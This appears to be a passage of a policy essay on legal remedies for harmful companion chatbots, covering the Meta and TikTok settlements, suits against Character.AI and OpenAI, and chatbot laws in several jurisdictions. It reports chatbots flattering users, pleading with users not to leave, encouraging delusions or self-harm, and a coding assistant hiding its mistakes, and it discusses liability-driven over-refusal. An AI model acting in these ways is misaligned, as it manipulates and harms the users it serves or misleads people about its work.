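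Oddly, Meta pays more if its rivals join. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, describes this as a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors, and says she has found no precedent for it. Meta may expect to recover some of the $5 billion by keeping teenagers who would otherwise have left for TikTok, or it may doubt it will ever have to pay.

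TikTok settled with Alabama in September 2026. It agreed to pay the state $116.2 million and will pay another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. Keller says its product commitments are considerably weaker than Meta's. A weaker agreement with one state almost certainly doesn't count as accepting similar duties, and YouTube doesn't appear to have joined, so the stricter limits haven't taken effect.

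TikTok's agreement may even let Meta ask Alabama for lighter duties. Bansal and Hendrix describe a clause that requires a state to give Meta the same treatment if it settles comparable claims with a rival on easier terms. Such a clause helps persuade a company to settle first, but it also means that a rival's weaker agreement can later reduce that company's duties.

Under another clause, the condition that rivals have joined can fail if a new competitor with a similar app gains at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months. Character.AI's users spent far more time than that, but the company had only 2.1 million American accounts declared as belonging to under-18s, and a court might not consider a companion chatbot similar to Instagram. A teenager blocked from Instagram at midnight can therefore open a companion app without affecting the settlement.

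### Lawsuits against chatbot makers

So far, no court appears to have found a chatbot maker liable for an injury to a user. Some plaintiffs have settled, some have defeated a company's motion to dismiss, and many are waiting.

The most important ruling came in a case over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. But she was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. In January 2026, Character.AI and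 Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so a jury never heard the evidence.

The same month, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character Technologies, alleging that the company put profit ahead of children's safety and exposed children to sexual content and encouragement to harm themselves. In October 2026, dozens of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. According to Bot Mutiny, they claimed that the company marketed its app as harmless entertainment although it knew of serious risks. Their notice only reserved the right to object and did not ask the court to rule on that claim.

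OpenAI faces similar allegations. Eight state attorneys general sued it on October 14, 2026, and Florida had sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

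More than a dozen private suits against OpenAI are also pending. In the best known, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that OpenAI weakened ChatGPT's safeguards on self-harm before his death. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The parents' allegation and OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's responses could both be true, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and still give harmful answers in the same conversation.

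In some ways chatbot makers are easier to sue than social media companies. Instagram can argue that a user wrote the harmful post, while a companion chatbot's messages come from the company's own model. The full conversation usually survives, so a jury can read what the chatbot told a teenager on the night he died. The plaintiff still has to show that the conversation caused the harm, which is difficult when the person was already ill.

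The lonely man would have a much weaker case. He is an adult who chose to use the app, he lost touch with his friends over two years, and no single message caused it. Few lawyers would take his case, because even if he won, the damages might not cover their costs. Liability gives companies a strong reason to fix replies about suicide and to protect minors, but much less reason to stop a companion chatbot from pleading with an adult who tries to end a chat. Character.AI's main response to its lawsuits fit this pattern, barring teenagers from open-ended chat but keeping it for adults.

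### When a company can't pay

The threat of a lawsuit also depends on how much money the company has. If p is the yearly chance of losing, A the award and W the most that the company could pay, its expected loss is

p × min(A, W)

In the worked example, a 5% chance of a $676 million award gave the company an expected loss of $33.8 million, equal to the full cost of the fix. If the company had only $50 million, its expected loss would be at most $2.5 million a year, however large the award, which is far less than the fix would cost. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

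Character.AI comes close to this example. It filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The two sales announced in December would raise just over $52 million, but bankruptcy costs will use up some of that, so people with injury claims may recover little. A sale through bankruptcy also usually frees the buyer from the old company's debts. The buyer can therefore keep running the same app for the adults who are attached to it without paying for the app's past harms. It would still be liable for what the app does under its ownership.

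Plaintiffs can sometimes sue a richer partner, as Garcia did with Google. A legislature could also require companion apps to carry liability insurance. An insurer that expected to pay for harm would charge more to cover an app that pleads with users to stay, so even a small company would have a reason to remove that behavior before anyone sued. But insurers have little experience with claims over dependence, so they may refuse coverage or charge careful and careless companies the same price.

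### What existing rules require of chatbots

Most of the new chatbot laws require companies to disclose information to users or respond to a crisis. Few address the chatbot behavior that makes people dependent.

| Rule | Main duties | Adults | General assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Plan for suicidal users; break reminders for minors every three hours | Partly | Probably, if they can meet social needs |
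| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | Plan for suicidal users; a reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human | Yes | Only if they simulate a lasting relationship |
| Connecticut's 2023 privacy law, in force for minors' data since October 2024 | Limits on design features that significantly extend use | No | Probably |
| China's draft rules on humanlike AI, published December 2025 | No dependence as a design goal; intervention when users become dependent | Yes | When they interact emotionally |
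| Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025 | No manipulation that causes significant harm | Yes | Yes |

Under SB 243, an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In the worked example, if 25,100 users (about 5% of the dependent users) each won $1,000 every year, the company would lose as much as it saves by leaving the behavior in place. But users can sue only if the company breaks one of the law's specific duties, and flattering an adult doesn't break any of them. An early version of the bill would have required companies to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to chat more, but California's legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

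New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year, from a company that breaks the state's law. That is easily enough to make a company display a reminder, which costs almost nothing. The penalty alone would not be enough to justify a fix that loses the company $25.1 million, although a court could also order the company to comply. New York's better-known SAFE for Kids Act covers only social media, where it restricts addictive feeds and overnight notifications for minors.

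China's draft comes closest to addressing dependence directly. It would bar companies from designing a service to replace human contact or make people dependent. Companies would have to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and make it easy to leave an emotional companion. A company that complied could hardly keep sending the guilt-inducing goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found. However, these assessments would require close monitoring of private conversations, in a country where companies have little power to refuse government requests for data.

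The AI Act's ban on manipulation covers adults and general assistants, and the largest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Proving a breach is hard because a regulator has to show that the system materially distorted a person's behavior and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Flattery that users enjoy and that harms them slowly might not meet that test.

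The EU has moved faster on social media. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations broke the Digital Services Act because TikTok had not properly assessed how they could harm users, including adults. TikTok can respond to the finding, and if the Commission confirms it, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. The Commission has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act that would address addictive design more broadly.

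### A duty of loyalty

The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a broader duty in 2021. They argued that a company people trust with their information should owe them loyalty, meaning it may not design its product in ways that conflict with their best interests. Jack Balkin had earlier compared such companies to doctors and lawyers, whose patients and clients can't easily check their work.

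This would change the inequality itself, because harm to users would get its own term. If H is the value of the harm that a fix prevents, the company would have to make the fix when

L + R + D + H > U + C

In the worked example, that happens when H is more than $25.1 million, or about $50 a year for each of the 500,000 dependent users. Losing touch with friends surely harms most people by more than $50 a year.

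Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't be loyal to its users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders. That tension is real, but directors already have to obey laws that reduce profit, and law firms earn money while owing duties to clients. A more practical difficulty is deciding what a user's best interests are. Loyalty to the lonely man means giving him the warm companion he chose if Becker and Murphy are right about him, but helping him close the app on Friday night if Gruber and Köszegi are right.

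A court wouldn't always have to settle that disagreement. It could ask which version the man chose in advance and whether the company made that choice hard to carry out. It could also look for documents like Meta's, in which staff recommended a fix for users' sake and managers rejected it to protect growth. These tests would catch only the clearest cases of disloyalty. But companies would find it much harder to predict which documents might be used against them, and some would respond by writing less down.

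### Notice and support before withdrawal

A sudden fix can hurt the people it is supposed to protect, so a law could require notice, a way to save conversations, and help for distressed users. China's draft rules would require companies to tell users before taking a service offline. American companies generally have to give such notice only if their own terms promise it.

Requiring a company to support dependent users raises the cost of making a fix. At $5 for each dependent user in the worked example, support would cost $2.5 million. When users depend only on the product, the fix earns the company $2.9 million, so about $0.4 million would remain. A duty meant to protect dependent users could therefore discourage a company from changing a product that harms them.

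The rule could avoid some of this by exempting urgent fixes. OpenAI could not sensibly have given two weeks' notice before it withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o. A legislature could also require companies to fund support in advance, for example by making a companion app set aside a little money for each active user. The company would then pay more as more people became attached, whether or not it made a fix, so the cost of support would no longer be a reason to avoid fixing the product.

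### Limits on engagement as a training target

A law could forbid companies from rewarding a model for keeping people talking. This would rule out the method Chai described, in which a reply scored well if the user kept sending messages. An inspector could check compliance by reading the training code and data, which is easier than proving what an employee intended.

Such a rule would do less about user ratings, which also led models to flatter users. Banning ratings would go too far, since a thumbs-down often points to a real mistake. To work, the rule would also have to cover how a company decides which model to release after an A/B test. It might require the company to measure harm in the same test and to explain in writing why it chose a version that was more harmful.

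Companies can fairly object that engagement data contains useful information. The programmer comes back to a chatbot that solves her problems, and a model trained without that data might serve her less well. Conversation length is a worse signal, because the best assistant for her is often the one that lets her finish quickly. A narrower version of the rule would let companies measure return visits but bar them from using conversation length as a reward, especially in companion products.

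### Taking one's data elsewhere

European privacy law already lets people obtain the personal data they have given a company in a form that another company can use. This right may not cover what a chatbot has inferred about them, which could be most of its memory. A stronger right to move data would include those memories and the description of a companion's character, but not the model itself.

Portability makes switching easier, so it would strengthen a company's incentive to fix a coding assistant that hides its mistakes. But it could also cause a companion app that flatters people to lose more users if it became candid, unless rivals had to follow the same rules. A legislature would protect the lonely man better by combining portability with duties that apply to all companies than by relying on portability alone.

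### Speech, privacy, overblocking and small firms

American courts may strike down some of these rules because the First Amendment limits the government's power over speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of a California law on addictive feeds stand but blocked a provision that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. Less than a year later, Meta agreed to the same measure in its settlement. Keller sees this as a way for governments to obtain through private agreement what the Constitution would stop them from enacting, while giving teenagers and other users no chance to challenge it. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement With State Attorneys General* lists a related criticism, that the agreement is "regulatory capture via litigation".

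The free-speech objection is strongest against rules about what a chatbot may say. A law that forbids a companion chatbot to write "I need you" when a user leaves restricts particular words, and a court would probably want strong evidence of harm. A law about which measurements a company may use to train its model is easier to defend because it doesn't single out any message. But a rule that changes what a model tends to say will affect speech, however it is worded. The ruling in Garcia's case leaves open how much protection a chatbot's output gets, and higher courts have not settled the question.

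Rules that protect only minors create a serious privacy problem. To give teenagers a different product, a company has to estimate or verify everyone's age, which may mean collecting identity documents or scanning faces. Adults who discuss an illness or a marriage with a chatbot have good reason not to want their names attached to those conversations. Rules that cover all users avoid this problem. A company doesn't need to know anyone's age to stop its companion chatbots from pleading with users to stay, and a rule against such pleading would also protect lonely adults.

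Liability can also lead companies to make their chatbots refuse too much. If a chatbot helps a frightened person through a bad night, the company earns almost nothing, but if the conversation goes wrong, it may face a lawsuit. The cheapest response is to end every conversation that mentions sadness, even though some people have no one else to talk to at that hour. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have restricted companion chatbots for minors because he feared it could lead to a total ban on minors using them. Legislatures can reduce the problem by aiming liability at specific design choices, such as rewarding a model for longer conversations, and by protecting companies that follow a tested procedure when a user is in distress. However, a protected company might follow the procedure and ignore evidence that it doesn't work.

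Compliance also costs a small company proportionally more. A $500,000 annual audit would take 10% of a company's revenue if it earns $5 million, but less than 0.2% of the $290 million in the worked example. Legislatures often exempt small firms for this reason, and China's draft would require a security assessment only once a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. But someone who leaves a large company's app after a fix may well move to a small one, which can be just as harmful. Rules with low fixed costs, such as a ban on obstructing goodbyes, could apply to every company, while audits and detailed measurement could apply only to companies above a certain size.
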